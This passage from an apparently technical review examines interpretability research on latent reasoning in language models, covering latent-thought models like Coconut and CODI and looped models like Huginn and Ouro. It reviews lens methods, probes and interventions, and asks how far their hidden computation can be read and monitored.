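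Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, draw the opposite conclusion from similar numbers. They trained a linear map to turn latent thoughts into the vectors a model produces when it writes the same steps. The map's output closely matched those vectors, and they describe the thoughts as faithful, compressed versions of written reasoning. But they compared the map only with using no map. A map could score well by always returning something close to the average written step, so a map trained on thoughts from the wrong problems would be a better control.

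Their interventions suggest that the model relied only slightly on the thoughts. Removing all of them changed 10.7% of answers, and transplanting thoughts from another problem changed 2.5%, whereas transplanting written reasoning changed 95%. Small edits calculated to favour a particular answer changed up to 24%. This shows that the thoughts can steer the model, but not that they normally do.

### Monitoring without the text

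Some newer systems include a way to read the thought vectors. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* describes a model with a decoder that turns these vectors into written steps. On about half of the questions, the decoded text contained every intermediate result in the right order, more often than lens readouts from other latent models did. Like other verbalisers, such a decoder could produce plausible steps that the vectors don't encode. To test for this, the researchers changed a number in the question so that an intermediate result changed too. The decoded text usually gave the new result, and the model's answer followed from it far more often than in the other models.

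*Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) gives a vision-language model its own latent thoughts and prompts it to describe them. Like other methods that put latent thoughts into words, it has no human-readable ground truth to train on or check against.

A monitor may not need a description of the model's reasoning. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) trains a small network to predict which of four candidate answers a GPT-2 version of CODI will give. The network came close to a verbaliser's accuracy with 1/648 of the computation. Such a network could help decide whether to let a model continue. But it only works for outcomes that someone has listed and labelled beforehand, whereas written reasoning can reveal a plan that nobody thought to look for.

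All the Coconut and CODI models described here learned from written steps, which may be why their thoughts are readable. For arithmetic, these steps were mostly bare equations generated by GPT-4, so the intermediate results were numbers, most of which had their own tokens. Liang and Pan tested how much the written steps matter by removing parts of CODI's training. The intermediate results stayed readable when they removed only the term that aligns the student with the teacher, but not when they also stopped training the model to write the steps. Cywinski and colleagues expect that models trained purely by reinforcement learning, with no written reasoning to imitate, could develop representations that the logit lens can't read.

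## Reasoning by repeating layers

A recurrent-depth model, or looped model, applies the same layers several times before it produces each token. This adds computation without adding parameters or written text. The extra computation updates the vectors at existing positions, whereas Coconut and CODI add a new position for each latent thought.

Much of the interpretability work on these models covers two open models, Huginn and Ouro. They differ in how training treats the vectors between repetitions, which affects what a lens can read.

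### Huginn and Ouro

Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, has only eight layers. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, divide them into three groups. Two opening layers turn the prompt into a vector $e$ at each position, a core of four layers repeats, and two closing layers, called the coda, prepare the result for the unembedding matrix. The core starts from random noise $s_0$ and receives $e$ again at every repetition:

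$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1})$$

With 32 repetitions, the computation is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers deep. The number of repetitions varied randomly during training, with an average of 32, and only the prediction after the coda counted towards the loss.

Ouro, introduced by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, has no separate opening or closing layers. It runs its whole stack four times. The larger version, Ouro-2.6B, has 48 layers, which makes 192 layer applications. The prompt enters only once, at the start of the first loop. At the end of every loop, the model applies the same output step, and training scores the prediction. If $\ell_t$ is the prediction error after loop $t$, and $p_t$ is the probability that a learned gate would stop the model there, the loss for one token is

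$$\sum_{t=1}^{4} p_t\,\ell_t - \beta H(p)$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, which is highest when all four are equal. This term counters the tendency of training to shift all the weight to the last loop, so every loop has to end in a usable prediction. At the end of a loop, the logit lens shows exactly what Ouro would output if it stopped there. In Huginn, the equivalent reading has to go through the coda.

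### Two lenses that disagree

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for step-by-step reasoning in Huginn on problems such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?", with prompts that told it to give only the answer. They ran 16 repetitions and decoded the output of every layer with two lenses. One was the logit lens. The other, the coda lens, first passes the vector through the closing layers $C$:

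$$\mathrm{CodaLens}(s) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(C(\mathrm{norm}(s)))\big)$$

These are the top five tokens for one question at the last repetition:

| Core layer | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| Fourth | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The coda normally receives only the fourth layer's output, so the absence of numbers in its readout of the first layer is weak evidence about what that layer contains. On the fourth layer, the coda lens is the model's own output step, so it shows what Huginn would answer if it stopped at that repetition.

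*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason for the disagreement between layers. As Huginn repeats its core, each of the four layers' outputs settles towards a different fixed vector. The state therefore moves in a cycle, and a lens that works at one point in the cycle may not work at the next.

Lu and colleagues then tracked the ranks of intermediate and final results in arithmetic questions, using the best layer for each lens. If a model works through 2 * 3 + 1 in steps, 6 should appear near the top of the readout before 7. They used 67 questions that the model answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. Both results rose in rank within the first few repetitions, and the final result generally ranked higher. In most examples their order reversed at around the sixth repetition,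 which Lu and colleagues suggest might reflect a re-evaluation of the answer.

They compared these ranks only with that of the word "the". Once Huginn is predicting a number, any digit should outrank "the", so the rise of the 6 doesn't show that the model calculated it. A digit unrelated to the problem would have been a better control. The coda lens also has the tuned lens's weakness, because the coda was trained to produce the next token, not the step before it.

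Huginn's accuracy gave little sign of hidden reasoning either. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, it rose from 3.1% with 4 repetitions to 4.9% with 32, and going beyond 32 didn't help. When Huginn wrote out its reasoning, it scored 24.9% under the same strict marking. Lu and colleagues found little evidence of latent step-by-step reasoning but don't rule it out.

### Following "Italy" across a loop

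In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) adapted the J-lens, which estimates how a vector affects later ones, by treating each application of a layer as a separate layer. Counted this way, Ouro-2.6B has 192 layers, and Huginn with 16 repetitions has 68. When they used the final layer as the target, as is usual, the lens returned punctuation throughout Ouro's first three loops. They therefore calculated the average slopes for nearer targets, such as the end of the current loop.

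With these lenses, the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is" gave "boots" and "shoe" in the first loop and "Italy" from the second loop onwards. This content had already been present, but the first lens couldn't detect it.

To find out what happens between loops, they took a vector from the middle of the second loop and multiplied it by the average Jacobian from there to the middle of the third loop. "Italy" was readable in the model's actual vectors at both points, but the multiplied vector no longer contained it. Its component in the "Italy" direction was about a tenth of that of the actual third-loop vector, and no stronger than for a control concept.

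Distance alone doesn't explain this, because in Qwen3.6-27B, a standard model, "Italy" survived the same kind of calculation across 39 layers. It survived even though the calculated vector resembled the real one less overall (a cosine similarity of 0.19) than in Ouro (0.31–0.45). Wang and Reid argue that Ouro has to turn its conclusions into a next-token prediction at the end of each loop and then back into a form it can work with in the next, which an average slope can't capture.

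They say that the content is "destroyed" at the boundary and that the next loop derives it again. But Ouro receives the prompt only once, so whatever the third loop uses to recover "Italy" must be in the vectors that the second loop passes on. It could be the concept in another form or just the words of the riddle. The Italy test can't distinguish these two possibilities, and it follows only one concept in one prompt.

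Edits to the model support the idea that later loops reconstruct the information they use. Wang and Reid swapped one concept for another, as in the earlier change from "spider" to "ant". Making the swap in loops 2, 3 and 4 changed the answer as intended in 38% of 192 trials, compared with 21% for loop 2 alone. When the swap in loop 2 alone failed, the new answer had a median rank of 7 at the end of that loop but fell to 44 by the last loop, while the original answer returned to first place.

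Removing a single concept's direction in loop 2 changed none of the 42 correct answers, but removing the ten directions that best described each vector left only 6 of them correct.

### A window of two repetitions

In Huginn, each lens worked only within one or two repetitions of its target. For the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", "Tokyo" ranked first at repetitions 2–3 with the lens aimed at repetition 4, and at repetition 7 with the lens aimed at repetition 8. With the two lenses aimed at later repetitions, it ranked first at repetitions 10–11 and 14–15. Together, the four lenses show that "Tokyo" stays readable from the second or third repetition onwards, although any one of them alone would suggest that it appears briefly and then vanishes.

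Huginn seems to keep recalculating "Tokyo" from the prompt rather than simply storing it. When Wang and Reid replaced the repeated input $e$ with one from a prompt that differed by a single word, the output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when only the last few repetitions received the new input. The old answer faded within about two repetitions.

### Training the output layer at many depths

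Wang and Reid also measured how often the plain logit lens's top token matched the token the model wrote next. It matched 64–71% of the time at the ends of Ouro's loops, but only 1–7% of the time in the middle of a loop. Blayney and colleagues found the same pattern on multiple-choice questions. Within Ouro's later loops, the logit lens's accuracy fell as the early layers moved the vectors away from the form that $W_U$ reads, and then recovered.

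Huginn's rate was 15–25% throughout the repeated core, while Qwen's never exceeded 9% in its middle layers. Huginn's training scored only the final prediction, but the number of repetitions varied, so the same output layer had to read states from many depths. Wang and Reid think this made all those depths partly readable. This is plausible, but testing it would require training otherwise identical models with fixed and varying numbers of repetitions.

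They also link this training to what a model can put into words. When they swapped a concept that Huginn had computed and was about to name, the replacement appeared among its top five tokens in 98% of trials. When they injected a concept unrelated to the task and asked what the model was thinking of, none of the 97 concepts reached Huginn's top 100 tokens, while Ouro ranked the injected concept first in 31% of trials. For "lightning", the strongest injection raised the word from rank 7,524 to 8 in Ouro, but only from 15,969 to 3,151 in Huginn.

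The 98% and the zero aren't directly comparable. The swap edited every position, including the one where the model answers, while the injection edited only the user's instruction, so the concept still had to reach the answer through attention. That was also true for Ouro, so it doesn't explain the difference between the models.

Wang and Reid's explanation is that Ouro's training scored a prediction after every loop. Huginn also recalculates everything from the prompt, which could have erased the injected concept. That wouldn't explain why Qwen failed too. But Gurnee and colleagues had reported success with injected concepts in a standard transformer, so training every loop's output can't be the only way to produce this ability.

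### Checks before trusting a readout

Wang and Reid draw several practical rules from the readings that misled them:

- Aim the lens at a nearby target, and confirm that it ranks a known concept far above chance and that editing the concept's direction changes the answer as predicted. Overall agreement with the model's output is a poor test, because the Qwen lens that carried "Italy" across 39 layers agreed with the final output only 2% of the time.
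- Compare layers only at equal distances from their targets. With four unevenly spaced targets, concepts seemed to accumulate as Huginn repeated its core. With a target at every repetition, the trend flattened out.
- Repeat the measurement with a second way of extracting concepts, and remove several directions as well as one. Two of their own findings disappeared under a different extraction method.
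- Make sure that the slopes aren't zero because of a software setting. Huginn's code can run repetitions without tracking gradients, which makes every slope through them exactly zero without an error message.

The J-lens measures influence on later vectors, so it may miss a word that the model is storing for later but not currently using, and no check removes this limitation.

### What remains of the earlier doubts

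A suitable lens can find the same concept at every repetition, so an unreadable layer is now much weaker evidence that Huginn lacks a concept. But the concept found for the sushi question, "Tokyo", is the answer, and the intermediate step would be "Japan". The closest thing to an intermediate step was "French", which was readable by the third repetition for a question about the currency of the country with the Eiffel Tower. However, "French" could also be the start of an answer, "French franc".

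On the boot riddle, "Italy" barely appeared and Huginn wrongly answered "Euro". Swapping the intermediate concept worked on only 5 of 90 two-step questions, though Huginn had answered only 25 of them correctly before the swap. The evidence that Huginn reasons step by step is therefore still weak, and its score on GSM8K is still low.

The two studies also disagree about the fourth core layer. With the logit lens, Lu and colleagues found this layer the least readable, whereas Wang and Reid found that the probability of the next token peaked there. The first study used arithmetic and the second used ordinary chat replies, which may explain the difference.

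### Do the extra repetitions add steps?

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) read eight looped models through their own output steps after every repetition. In six of them, including all four versions of Ouro tested, the model's choice was already final for 76–89% of the tokens in an answer after the first repetition. For Huginn, the figure was only 33% at that point, and it took 8–11 of the model's 16 repetitions to reach 90%.

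These averages could hide a few tokens that need several steps, because many tokens in a written answer are easy to predict. But harder maths problems didn't make the models change their choices noticeably more often. Computation can also continue after a model has settled on a choice. Luo and Yu (2026) found in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* that the scores of candidate answers in Huginn and Ouro-1.4B can keep changing after the leading answer is fixed.

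*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) shows how easily a search for intermediate values can fail. At the last token of a maths question, an ordinary probe on Ouro-1.4B identified a digit copied from the question only 15–23% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Merin then made ten versions of each question that differed only in that digit, and subtracted their average activation from each version's activation. A probe on the result identified the digit 92–97% of the time, so the digit had been present but differences between questions had hidden it.

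A successful probe can also mislead, because it may be detecting the numbers that go into a calculation rather than the result. After controlling for this, Merin found a faint trace in Ouro-1.4B of the unwritten sum in problems such as 30 + 30 − 13 (here, 60). The trace accounted for under 1% of the remaining variance, and the model might have produced it by working backwards from the answer. Replacing it changed the answer in about 4% of cases, so it's unclear whether Ouro uses the sum.

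The best evidence that later loops add a reasoning step comes from an experiment that didn't translate anything into words. Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, gave Ouro lists of facts such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue", and asked "What color is in Bob's box?" Ouro-2.6B's accuracy rose from 65% after the first loop to 99.5% after the third. On questions that needed only one fact, it was already nearly perfect after the first loop.

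They then copied attention queries from the third loop into the first, in every layer but only at the position where the model answers. These vectors determine which information a position takes from elsewhere in the prompt. The change corrected 97% of the questions that the model had got wrong after the first loop and right after the third. Queries from a different question corrected 21%, about the rate expected from guessing among four colours. In Ouro-1.4B the figures were 90% and 24%, but only when the researchers ranked the four colours against each other, because that model's first loop didn't produce a colour by itself.

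To test what the queries encode, Mu and Wang moved them between lists in which Bob had different boxes. When the queries came from a list where he had box A, Ouro-2.6B gave the new list's colour for box A 48% of the time and the old list's answer 8% of the time. The queries therefore seem to encode the intermediate step, the box, more than the answer. In another 35% of cases, the model gave the colour on the line where the old answer had been, so the queries also partly encode a position in the list. On natural questions, copying queries helped less in Ouro-2.6B and not at all in Ouro-1.4B. Moving them between questions did not redirect the model to a different intermediate step.
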